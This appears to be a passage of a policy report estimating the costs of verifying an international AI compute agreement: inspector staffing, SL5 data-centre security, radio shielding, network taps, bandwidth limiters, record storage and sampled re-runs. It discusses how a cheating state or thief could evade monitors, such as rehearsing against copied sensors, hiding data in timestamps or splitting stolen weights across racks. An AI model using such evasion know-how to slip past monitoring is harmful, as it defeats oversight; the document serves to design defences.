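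The host country may also object to particular inspectors. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Barring Inspectors* reports that Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment experts. The draft AI agreement would let both sides approve the members of a challenge inspection team, so a country could reject the best specialists too. The inspectorate would therefore have to train more people than it expected to send.

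Every inspector needs an escort, so 48 days of visits also use at least 48 days of the operator's staff time. If each pod had to be switched off during its check, the operator would lose about 15,600 chip-hours by opening 244 pods for half an hour each. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is worth roughly $47,000, much less than the cost of the inspectors.

A shortage of inspectors could be far more expensive. Under the draft agreement, operators would have to switch off chips whenever the inspectorate couldn't be sure how they were being used. At the same rental price, a site with 100,000 idle chips would lose $7.2 million a day, more than a round-the-clock resident team costs in a year. Operators would have good reason to want a well-staffed inspectorate, and might agree to pay for it through fees, as US nuclear plants do.

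International funding is less dependable. The IAEA asked its members for a 2026 budget that would keep up with inflation, but they agreed only to hold it at the 2025 level. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that countries owed the agency €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of what it had billed them for 2025. Only the United States and China would initially fund the draft AI agreement. If they paid equal shares, either could halve the inspectorate's income by withholding its payment.

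### Outside auditors in the United States

In late 2026, the nearest thing to an AI inspectorate is the external auditors that American companies have agreed to hire but have not yet hired. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

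The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. Neither report gives a price or the size of an audit team, or indicates that auditors will visit data centres. The auditors will probably spend most of their time on documents, test results and interviews.

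Their independence is also limited, since each company will choose its own auditor. A rival government would not accept such an auditor's word that a data centre was obeying a bandwidth limit. But if the companies published what they paid and how many days the auditors worked, the contracts could provide a daily rate for inspecting AI companies to replace the one from nuclear inspections.

### How data centres differ from missile plants and reactors

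Most large data centres belong to private companies, which might challenge inspections in court or demand compensation. The precedents suggest that governments can overcome these obstacles. Besides the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, Scher and colleagues cite American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site. But in both cases the inspectors work for the plant's own government, and an American company would have more reason to worry about a Chinese inspector in its server rooms.

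Even without touching a computer, an inspector could learn a lot about a company's plans from the number of chips, the way they are connected and the arrival of new hardware. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with similar worries by letting the host of a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and offer access to a random selection of rooms. The same rules could work for pods if the inspectors made the selection and could still see the cables and switches. Covering everything else before each visit would add to the operator's costs and be difficult at short notice.

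Data centres also change much faster than the places arms inspectors usually visit. If an operator replaces its chips every four years, a site with 100,000 chips installs about 25,000 new ones a year, enough to rebuild almost four pods every week. After each rebuild, inspectors would have to count the new chips, check the new wiring and reseal the cabinets. Four visits a year would leave dozens of rebuilt pods unchecked for weeks, and there would be enough work to keep a resident team busy.

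## Engineering designs: what physical security costs

A bandwidth limit fails if data can leave a pod by another route. To prevent this, the verifier needs guards around the site, doors that record who goes through them, cameras that reveal tampering, metal shielding against radio signals, and sensors that detect unexpected transmissions. The pods must also have no network connection except the capped link. The cost depends mostly on how capable the likely cheater is and how much hidden traffic the verifier can tolerate.

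### From ordinary security to SL5

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND set out five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Largely part of an ordinary data centre's price |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No separate published estimate |
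| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | No separate published estimate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |

Commercial data centres already have fences, guards, cameras and badge readers, and some are buying more. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes a vendor reporting a sharp rise in enquiries, and says some sites use robot dogs. A later RAND report, on protecting research secrets, says most leading AI developers may already do what the lower levels require.

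Data centres are much further from reaching the upper levels. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that today's AI data centres are not on track to withstand state attackers. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), ordinary standards rarely cover stray electronic signals except at classified sites.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public account of SL5. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the servers sit in shielded, windowless rooms with no wireless devices, behind interlocking double doors. Guards have to answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. The network has no outside connections, and the computers that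 hold the weights form a separate enclave inside it.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They argue that the work has to start now because buildings and chips take years to plan. But builders don't yet have a settled standard to estimate costs for. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, lists RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 draft and a separate government framework (NIST, 2026).

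### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 facility, which would run finished models and protect them from the most advanced states. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing information between the parts work as intended. Each component would have only the functions it needs, which reduces what attackers can target and what engineers must prove.

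The facility would be awkward to use because it would have limited outside connections, its software would stay fixed, and few people could go inside. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

RAND believes such a facility could be built today with proven technology and recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Its summary of the design gives no price, throughput or construction time.

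In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, recommends small pilot sites for inference, followed by full-scale government-owned facilities. Nevo says the full-scale programme would need "tens of billions in funding", but doesn't separate security from the rest of the construction. An ordinary AI data centre can cost that much too. At the prices used in the previous section, a site with a million H100-equivalents would need about $10 billion for the building and $31 billion for chips.

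Nevo also wrote that no existing facility or plan could allow full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. RAND's later design doesn't really contradict this, because it restricts use considerably to improve security.

### What shielding costs

The price evidence for shielding is better. Governments have long built rooms that block radio signals, to keep secrets in or to protect electronics from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion at high altitude. According to WBDG, an online guide to building design, such a room needs steel plates with continuous welds, special doors, filters on power lines, and air ducts shaped to stop radio waves, and even a pinhole can weaken the shield.

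Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the power of a signal tenfold. The *EMP Protection Guidelines* (2019) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, estimate that many sites could get 30 dB of protection for far less than 1% of the cost of the system. They estimate that 80 dB would add 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system if the designers plan for it from the start.

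Other estimates are somewhat higher. A specialist named Caruso told Interference Technology that protection would add 5% to 8% to the cost of a new data centre building, and told Data Center Knowledge about 10%. Best EMP Solutions, a vendor, cites two experts whose estimates range from 3% to 10% for new buildings. For existing buildings, one expects 10% to 20% and the other more than 30%. These sources are not fully independent, because one of the two experts, William Radasky, also co-wrote the CISA guidelines.

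These percentages mostly refer to the building, which is about a quarter of the upfront cost of an AI data centre. A 3% to 10% increase in the price of a new building would therefore add roughly 0.7% to 2.4% to the upfront cost, and a 10% to 30% increase for an existing building would add 2.4% to 7%. The cost could be higher, because AI servers need unusually large amounts of power and cooling, and every cable, pipe and duct has to pass through the shield.

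Classified offices provide a rough check. In the United States, work with the most sensitive intelligence must be done in a secure room called a SCIF. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army's engineers, gives the extra cost as a multiple of an ordinary office's price. For a large, shielded SCIF facing a serious threat in the United States, the extra construction costs 1.4 times the office price, compared with 0.7 times without shielding. Security staff who watch the builders cost another 1.3 times the office price. At the guidance's example office price of $252 per square foot, the extra construction and security staff would together add about $680 per square foot.

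A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,390 racks of 72 chips. If each rack took up 40 square feet, including aisles, the machine rooms would cover 56,000 square feet. The extra cost would be about $38 million at 2012 prices. Area Development, a trade magazine, more recently gave a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for SCIFs. At the top of that range, the rooms would cost $56 million, or about 1% of the price of the racks, at $4 million each. Shielding an entire campus would cost far more. WBDG notes that several partial layers, such as reinforced concrete, lined walls and metal cases, are often much cheaper than one fully shielded building.

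Watching the construction can cost more than the extra construction. In the Army's example of an unshielded SCIF of 7,500 square feet, security staff cost $4 million in a friendly foreign country, where the extra construction cost $1.9 million. In the United States, the staff cost $1.7 million. A verifier that wanted to watch a rival build a new data centre should expect similarly large staff costs.

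### Tolerating a few kilobits per second

Physical security costs much less if the verifier can accept a small amount of hidden traffic. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys protections for existing buildings, with the goal of limiting hidden channels to a few kilobits per second.

The argument rests on a standard result in information theory. The highest possible data rate $C$ of a channel is

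$$C = B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ is the strength of the signal and $N$ is the strength of the noise. Shielding weakens the signal. The verifier can also add unpredictable noise, while sensors and inspections force a cheat to use weaker transmitters.

Limiting a channel with a gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kb/s requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Several defences can share this reduction. An enclosure that provides 30 dB of shielding weakens the signal a thousandfold, leaving a factor of about 1,400 for the noise and sensors to supply. A rule that allowed no leakage at all would give designers no point at which to stop, because more shielding could always reduce the signal further.

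MIRI calculates that a 5 kb/s channel would need more than three years to copy a model with 70 billion weights. A low-communication training run for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 13.4 MB/s, so three months of training would take more than 5,000 years over the same channel (625 bytes per second).

MIRI had in mind network taps, which are only useful if they capture nearly all the traffic. A bandwidth limit could probably tolerate larger leaks. Under a cap of 1 Mb/s, the permitted link can already carry 200 times as much as a 5 kb/s leak. Even a 50 kb/s leak would add only 5% to what a cheater could send through the permitted link.

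MIRI's example uses simple metal enclosures, power filters, noise generators and sensors around each group of eight 72-chip racks. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For a site with 100,000 chips, that is $6 million to $26 million. Enclosing each rack separately would require eight times as many enclosures, but even if the parts for one rack cost as much as those for a group of eight, the total would be only about 1% to 4% of the price of the racks.

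This is an early estimate from a three-week study, and MIRI recommends that someone build a prototype and try to defeat it. The prices assume mass production, but manufacturers currently make most of the power filters to order, largely by hand, so MIRI is unsure what they would cost in bulk.

Guards and inspections cost extra. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy $40 million of hardware, more than all the parts for a 100,000-chip site. If the inspectors found nothing, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the racks contained such a device. To bring that down to 1%, they would have to take apart about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion. MIRI suggests X-rays and selective tests of cheaper components, with complete teardowns partly as a deterrent.

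### A cheat who cannot afford to be caught

A data centre that guards secrets has failed if a thief succeeds once. Under an arms control agreement, the prover has failed if the verifier catches it once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows this model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating is a bad bet when

$$qL > G,$$

where $q$ is the chance of detection, $L$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain. The verifier can keep adding imperfect defences until the risk is too high, without having to make any of them perfect.

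Training across pods requires a hidden channel for the whole run, whereas stealing a password may require one for only a moment. If the defences had a 10% chance of detecting the channel each week, they would have a 94% chance of detecting it during a six-month run.

That calculation assumes an independent chance of detection each week, which may be too optimistic. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the defences and practise in secret until it had a reliable way to beat them. The verifier would then miss the cheating every week. MIRI's answer is to keep the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that the state can't be sure its copy is accurate.

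Even a high chance of detection may not deter a prover that expects only a mild protest or plans to leave the agreement soon. The guards must also be trustworthy, so MIRI suggests teams drawn from several organisations, whose members watch one another.

False alarms are also a problem. At one per pod each year, a site with 782 pods would have about two a day. If the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it routinely accepted excuses, a real violation could pass as a malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms, and to test the system first to learn what the usual faults look like.

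Leaks are tolerable only when the violation needs a lot of data. At 5 kb/s, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. An owner worried about spies may therefore want much tighter protection than the verifier does.

### What AI companies should pay for anyway

Much of this equipment would also help prevent the theft of model weights, so its full cost shouldn't be attributed to an agreement. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. As Rinberg and colleagues explain, if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. The SL5 draft goes further and requires hardware to enforce the cap around each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if every other defence fails.

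Strict limits can also harm users by holding back answers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models could send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

A cap that leaves room for a busy public service gives much weaker protection. A rack that sends 177 KB/s of answers, as in the earlier DeepSeek example, would take 44 days to send out R1's weights, which total 671 GB at one byte each. But a thief who controlled 1,390 such racks and took a different part of the model from each would need only about 45 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A company with a large public service would need to monitor the site's total traffic as well as limit each pod.

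The owner also bears the cost of encryption. NVIDIA reports that its confidential computing feature, which protects weights and user data while a model runs, retains up to 98% of normal inference performance. In NVIDIA's best case, the owner would need about 2% more hardware to make up the loss. Thiergart and colleagues don't consider current chips sufficient for SL5, partly because commercial protections don't cover physical attacks. A bandwidth limit doesn't need confidential computing, since the verifier only measures how much data crosses the boundary.

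A company that reached SL5 for its own protection would already have the guarded perimeter, secure doors, shielded rooms and vetted staff. The agreement would still add the cost of boundaries between pods, because the SL5 draft allows unrestricted training within an enclave. It would also add the cost of the verifier's own cameras and sensors.

However, companies may buy less security than they should. Nevo argues that they bear only part of the harm from an attack, and that a company which spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. If their security stays near the lowest levels, more of the perimeter's cost counts as a cost of the agreement. IAPS considers security simpler and more cost-effective when designers include it from the outset. The much higher estimates for shielding existing buildings are consistent with this.

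Customers might pay for some of the physical security. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argued that operators could gain customers' trust by giving outsiders access to tamper-evident cameras and reliable records of who enters. Operators could also use the records to show regulators that they were following security rules.

### Security against the owner

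The verifier can't rely on security that the owner controls. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building.

Cankaya argues that verification equipment has to be secure against both the owner and the verifier, who might try to steal the owner's secrets. Some systems would therefore need duplicates or joint control, such as two sets of cameras, doors that neither side can open alone, and mixed teams of guards. Parts that both sides rely on should be simple enough for both to inspect. The verifier's sensors should send nothing out of the building except an alarm, so that they can't be used to steal data.

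The resident inspectors described in the previous section could do some of the guarding, but they would complicate the owner's security. The SL5 draft requires a fully vetted employee to accompany every visitor at all times, so the site would need enough of these employees on duty for surprise inspections.

In other ways, a bandwidth limit requires less than SL5. A pod under a bandwidth limit can serve the public directly, within its cap, while the SL5 network couldn't because it has no outside connections. The pod's owner can also change its software at any time. Requiring full SL5 at every monitored site would impose large costs that have little to do with verification.

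### Running costs

Repairs would be slower because the SL5 draft requires two authorised people in secure areas at all times and an escort for outside technicians. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 14 failures a day. If each repair needed two escorts for two hours, escorting would take about 20,000 staff hours a year, or roughly 10 full-time staff.

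Idle chips could cost more than the escorts. If each repair took an extra day and stopped one tray of four chips, the site would lose about $1.5 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. If technicians had to shut down the whole 72-chip rack to open its enclosure, the loss would be about $26 million a year, or 1% of throughput. Over four years, the loss would be around $106 million, at least four times MIRI's estimate for the protective parts. Enclosures that let technicians replace one tray while the rest of the rack keeps running would be worth paying for.

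New hardware might also have to wait for inspection. If the site replaced a quarter of its chips each year and each new chip waited two weeks, it would lose another 1% of its capacity, worth about $25 million a year. The owner could avoid most of this loss by ordering the chips earlier or having inspectors check them before delivery.

Staff vetting is harder to price. For the most sensitive jobs, the SL5 draft calls for interviews with candidates and their references, close monitoring of staff at work and restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A small pool of approved technicians could also slow repairs when many machines fail at once.

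Delaying software upgrades could be the most expensive restriction. In the MLPerf video test described earlier, the eight-chip server became about a third faster between two rounds, presumably because of better software. An operator still using the earlier version would need about a third more hardware to match that performance. Most mature services would gain less from one update, but a facility with fixed software would fall further behind each year.

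Software changes would be slow under the SL5 draft too, because all code has to pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run near the weights. Researchers couldn't write or debug code interactively inside the enclave. Data too large to send under the outgoing cap would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. These restrictions are meant to protect secrets at SL5, and a verifier that only wanted to enforce a bandwidth limit could leave them out.

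## Parts and prices: monitoring hardware adapted from existing equipment

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could cheaply adapt existing products, which seems right for bandwidth limiters and for devices that record data entering and leaving a building. The parts would cost roughly 0.1% of a data centre's upfront cost, or less. Adaptation is harder inside the building, where links are much faster and some are copper. Most of the cost of using the devices would also come from things other than parts.

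### What a network tap does

A network tap copies the traffic on a link while the original continues to its destination. On optical fibre, the simplest tap is a splitter, made by fusing two fibres so that 5% or 10% of the light passes from one into the other. A splitter is a passive tap, which has no electronics and adds almost no delay. An active tap receives the data and sends it out again. It can send the data on a fixed schedule, which removes signals hidden in the timing, and overwrite spare fields where someone might hide a message.

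A processor next to the tap computes a hash of the copied data, a short number, typically 32 bytes long however much data goes in. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash completely. The tap adds the time, signs the hash with a secret key to prove where it came from, and sends it to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and ask for the matching data. The prover can't substitute other data because its hash would be different.

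The prover also needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, so the prover can recompute the hashes and compare them. Each side can then rely on its own chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has the two sides, rather than the tap, record when each hash arrives, because a compromised tap could hide data in the last digits of its timestamps.

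A bandwidth limiter needs no hashes or stored records, but it can't show what the chips were doing. Taps can support more specific rules, such as a ban on running unapproved models, and they don't have to slow the traffic.

### Stock exchanges and classified networks

The exchange operator Deutsche Börse records traffic at its Frankfurt data centre to establish the exact order of trades. According to a case study by Arista, which sold it the equipment, the exchange installed 60 devices over six months. The devices tap the traffic, timestamp it to within about a nanosecond, and are designed to capture every message even during bursts. Deutsche Börse (2019) reported capturing more than 260 order lines separately, and Deutsche Börse (2024) describes capturing all network traffic for monitoring.

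If each of the exchange's order lines runs at 10 Gb/s, together they can carry 2.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), over four times the traffic that Cankaya calculates for the edge of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. A single AI line can run at 400 Gb/s, 40 times as fast as one of the exchange's lines, but companies sell capture cards that handle two 200 Gb/s lines.

The exchange is a good precedent for high-speed recording under hostile conditions, because some traders want to hide what they did and regulators use the records as evidence. However, traders don't own the exchange's network or choose who maintains the taps, whereas the owner of an AI data centre does both unless an agreement provides otherwise.

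Classified networks are a better precedent for dealing with distrust of the hardware. Many devices on these networks use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An attacker at the factory therefore can't know in advance which part of the chip to sabotage. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA network card that technicians configure in a secure facility, and German authorities have approved it for national, EU and NATO data classified up to SECRET.

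But only the side using that card has to trust it. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore uses splitters and duplicate calculations instead of a chip that both sides would have to trust.

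Some of the equipment also still has to be adapted. Researchers have designed FPGA circuits that hash data at the necessary speed, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does so. The most advanced device for erasing hidden messages runs on a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built one with the logic fixed in an FPGA. Amodo's test with a DPU, described earlier, reached less than half of 400 Gb/s.

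Development should still be fairly cheap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $500,000 for six months. Specialists would then have to try to defeat the device, and this testing could easily cost more than building it.

### At the edge of the building

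Cankaya's April 2026 estimates start with a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs that sends 0.77 Gb/s of answers (the 96 MB/s described earlier). A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units, so it sends about 600 Gb/s in total. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for file transfers and other unmeasured traffic. The result, 60 Tb/s, would fill 150 lines of 400 Gb/s each.

Each line needs one FPGA and two transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back. Hashing and sorting the data would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. At $5,000 per FPGA and $450 per transceiver, the parts cost

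$$150 \times \$5{,}000 + 300 \times \$450 = \$885{,}000.$$

Colossus 1, a 200,000-GPU data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, cost about $9.3 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. The taps would add about 0.01% to that cost. Without the hundredfold margin, two lines would be enough, and the parts would cost less than $12,000.

A hardware bandwidth limiter could use the same parts. One FPGA and two transceivers cost $5,900, and a pod of 128 GPUs costs about $6 million at Colossus prices, including its share of the building. One limiter per pod would add about 0.1% to that cost, or $4.6 million in total for the 782 pods of a 100,000-chip site. Using three FPGAs from different suppliers in each limiter, to check one another, would raise the total to about $12 million, or 0.3%. These figures support Scher and Thiergart's claim, although the limiter's physical switch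 and tamper-resistant case would add to the cost.

### Inside the building

If an operator only runs finished models, taps around each pod may be enough, because the heavy traffic between chips stays within the pod. For training across many pods, the verifier would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the fast links inside it. Under a strict bandwidth limit, the pods can't exchange much data, so the inner taps would mainly provide extra protection.

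Storage links carry model weights, training data and copies of the model saved during training. They can be very busy for short periods. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's storage system, where traffic averages about 3 GB/s and peaks at about 40 GB/s. A unit of 256 GPUs has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in total. Cankaya thinks hashing equipment shared by many units only needs to handle about 12% of this, or 3 Tb/s per unit.

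Each unit would then need three to six FPGAs, for $15,000 to $30,000, plus $20,000 to $30,000 of parts to receive the light. Together, these cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the unit's $12 million price. An appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%, but the listed parts reach that range only if the operator also has to replace some transceivers, for about $40,000. Sharing equipment saves money, but it means the operator can't load a new model onto every unit at once without overloading the taps.

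The optical links that join units for training are faster still, carrying up to about 205 Tb/s per unit, counting both directions. That is roughly 270,000 times the traffic Cankaya calculates for a unit's outside connection. Putting a $5,000 FPGA on each of the unit's 256 fibres would cost $1.3 million, or 11% of the unit's price, excluding receivers and storage for the results.

Cankaya suggests recording random samples of the traffic instead. Every fibre gets a cheap splitter, and an optical switch connects one fibre at a time to a single FPGA. The switch costs $10,000 to $15,000 and the whole set-up about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price. It would record only about 0.01% of the traffic, but the prover can't predict which 0.01%, and one captured block of gradients is distinctive enough for the verifier to check against the declared training run.

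Taps on the shorter links within a unit would cost more, up to 1.5%. Operators often use multimode fibre there, which is cheaper but works only over short distances. Its signal has little strength to spare, and no suitable amplifier exists for the weak copy that a tap makes, so the operator would have to switch to single-mode fibre, which has a longer range. Cankaya estimates that this adds about 0.1% if the operator orders single-mode fibre from the start and about 1% if technicians replace the transceivers later. The industry is already moving towards single-mode fibre, so this cost should fall as operators build new sites.

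### Weak signals and copper cables

Even on single-mode fibre, a splitter reduces the margin that keeps a link reliable. Corning, which makes tap modules, tested them with 400 Gb/s transceivers and warns that a real link will probably also pass through other connectors. One extra pair can take another 0.25 dB, or about 6% of the light. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* calls taps on fast links complicated, especially as a do-it-yourself retrofit, and recommends including them in the original design. CommScope sells such designs, but Cankaya reaches a similar view from data on Meta's network, where some links already receive much less light than others. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large site.

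Google's data centres are harder to tap because they send data both ways along a single fibre at the same wavelength, and their optical switches already use up much of the available light. Over 9,000 of Google's TPU chips can work together inside one pod. If taps were only on the links between pods, a company could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any traffic between its chips crossing a tap.

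Copper links most clearly limit how far existing equipment can be adapted. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks connect their chips with copper because it is cheap and fast over a few metres. Monitoring hardware can simply split a light signal, but it has to receive an electrical one and retransmit it. At the speeds these links run, the cable may already have cut the signal's power by up to 45 dB, a factor of more than 30,000.

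One possible solution is to change the rack's switch chip so that it sends traffic samples to a monitoring port. This would add no delay, but only the manufacturer can do it. The other is to put a retimer, a chip that cleans up and repeats the signal, in each cable and copy the signal from inside the retimer. Standard retimers have no outlet for the copy, so their makers would have to add one. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, with at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on links between individual chips very difficult.

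A retimer would add at least 60 nanoseconds each time data passed through it. For DeepSeek-R1, with about 120 exchanges per token and two retimers on each path, the delay comes to about 14 microseconds per token. A user who receives 100 tokens per second waits 10 milliseconds for each, so the delay looks tolerable for inference. Getting the manufacturers to cooperate is probably the bigger problem, and governments might have to require it.

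The copper problem is growing because racks are getting larger. Cankaya lists 13.5 TB of fast memory for Nvidia's GB200 rack and about 150 TB for the planned NVL576, and thinks a single NVL576 could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. All the traffic between its chips would stay on copper. A bandwidth cap around the rack has the same weakness, since it wouldn't slow training inside. An agreement would have to limit the size of pods, require manufacturers to build in taps, or rely on records of what enters and leaves.

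Encryption could make some recordings useless, although most operators can save the keys and decrypt the traffic for a later check. Nvidia is developing systems in which the operator cannot access the keys held on the chips, so a verifier would probably have to ask operators to turn this feature off on the links it monitors.

### Enough parts for every data centre

A worldwide agreement would need few edge taps. Even with Cankaya's hundredfold margin, monitoring 15 million GPUs would take only about 11,000 FPGAs, and annual FPGA production is probably in the millions.

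Optical switches are scarcer. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and forecasts put annual output above 50,000 by 2029. At one switch for every 256 GPUs, 15 million GPUs would need about 58,600. Cankaya starts from 15 million GPUs but prints totals that correspond to 100 million. Those totals include 390,600 switches, which is almost eight years of output at 50,000 a year. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips to reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, but newer chips do more computing per link, so the number of switches needed should grow more slowly than total computing capacity.

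Cankaya therefore suggests starting with monitoring at the edges of buildings, adding storage taps within months or a year, and taking several years to cover the links between chips unless the need is urgent. An agreement that depended on monitoring those links would have to give manufacturers a reason to expand production well before it took effect.

### Installation and failures

The parts prices leave out labour, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of labour costs for AI data centres. Deutsche Börse took six months to install 60 devices. At that pace, installing the 150 edge taps would take 15 months, although a larger crew could work faster and an exchange has to be unusually careful about interruptions.

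Technicians have to disconnect a fibre to insert a splitter. Idling a unit of 256 GPUs for a day would cost about $18,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, compared with $25,000 for the sampling equipment. Shutting down a site with 200,000 GPUs for a day would cost $14.4 million, or 0.15% of the site's upfront cost. Operators could avoid most of this downtime by installing splitters when they replace chips or build a new hall.

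An active tap can also stop traffic if it fails. Cankaya gives the example of a unit that produces 50 billion tokens a day and sells them at $2 per million. A day without its outside connection would cost $100,000 in revenue, 17 times the price of another tap. Installing a backup on every line makes sense, and would raise the cost at the edge of the building only to 0.02%. Inspectors would also get some spares, since they may want to replace a splitter at short notice and take the old one apart in a laboratory.

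A passive tap keeps working without power, but it weakens the signal, which can cause brief errors, and one bad link can interrupt a training run that uses the whole site. If splitters on 200,000 links caused one extra failure a year for every 1,000 links, the site would have 200 extra failures a year. If each failure stopped the site for ten minutes, they would waste about $20 million of computing a year, which is about what the sampling equipment for the whole site would cost. The failure rate is an assumption, and Amodo is still testing how well splitters work at these speeds, so the true cost could be much lower or higher.

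### Stored records

The verifier only needs to store hashes, but the prover has to keep the data behind them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* works out a deliberately high estimate for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. With each token in its own 200-byte message, a year of output is

$$2\times10^{8} \times 200 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 1.26\times10^{18}\ \text{bytes},$$

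or 1,260 petabytes. This would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 TB. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, or roughly $26 million. That is nearly 0.6% of the upfront cost at Colossus prices, and about 60 times the price of the edge taps for a site that size. It doesn't include servers, electricity or backup copies.

The operator could spend far less on drives by storing only the token numbers and rebuilding the messages when the verifier asked for them. At two bytes per token, a year's drives would cost about $260,000. Every rebuilt message would have to match the original exactly, including its ID and time, or the hash would be wrong.

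Cankaya's hundredfold margin for unknown traffic matters much more for the cost of storage. If a site sent 100 times as much data and had to keep all of it for a year, the drives would cost $2.6 billion, more than half as much as the data centre. But much of the extra traffic might be copies of the same files, which the operator would need to store only once.

Storing records for a shorter period would also cut costs. Until May 2026, US civilian agencies that followed the highest tier of a federal logging rule had to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. Storing three days of records would cost less than 1% as much as storing a year's. But the verifier couldn't go back to older records with better software or after a tip from a whistleblower.

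Samples from the links between chips take up a lot of space. Cankaya suggests storing the captured data itself, since the prover may not be able to recreate it exactly. At 20 Gb/s, one unit of 256 GPUs would produce 216 TB a day. Storing a week of samples would require about $31,000 of drives, more than the $25,000 for the taps, and storing a year of them would cost about 13% of the price of the unit. The verifier would have to check and delete the samples quickly, or take far fewer.

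### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can check a recorded answer by running the declared model on the same input and seeing whether it gives the same answer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar check on randomly chosen outputs. The better an approved computation predicts each token, the less other data the prover can hide in the answers.

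As with the rack inspections described earlier, about 300 clean checks give the verifier 95% confidence that less than 1% of the requests broke the rules. With 3,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.1%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 checks a day would rule out violations above 0.028%, equivalent to the work of 56 GPUs. The fleet spends about one GPU-second on each request, so re-running 11,000 requests with the same efficiency would take about three GPU-hours a day. The re-runs would probably be less efficient because the checking computers can't batch thousands of users together, but even if they took a hundred times as much GPU time, they would need only about 13 GPUs.

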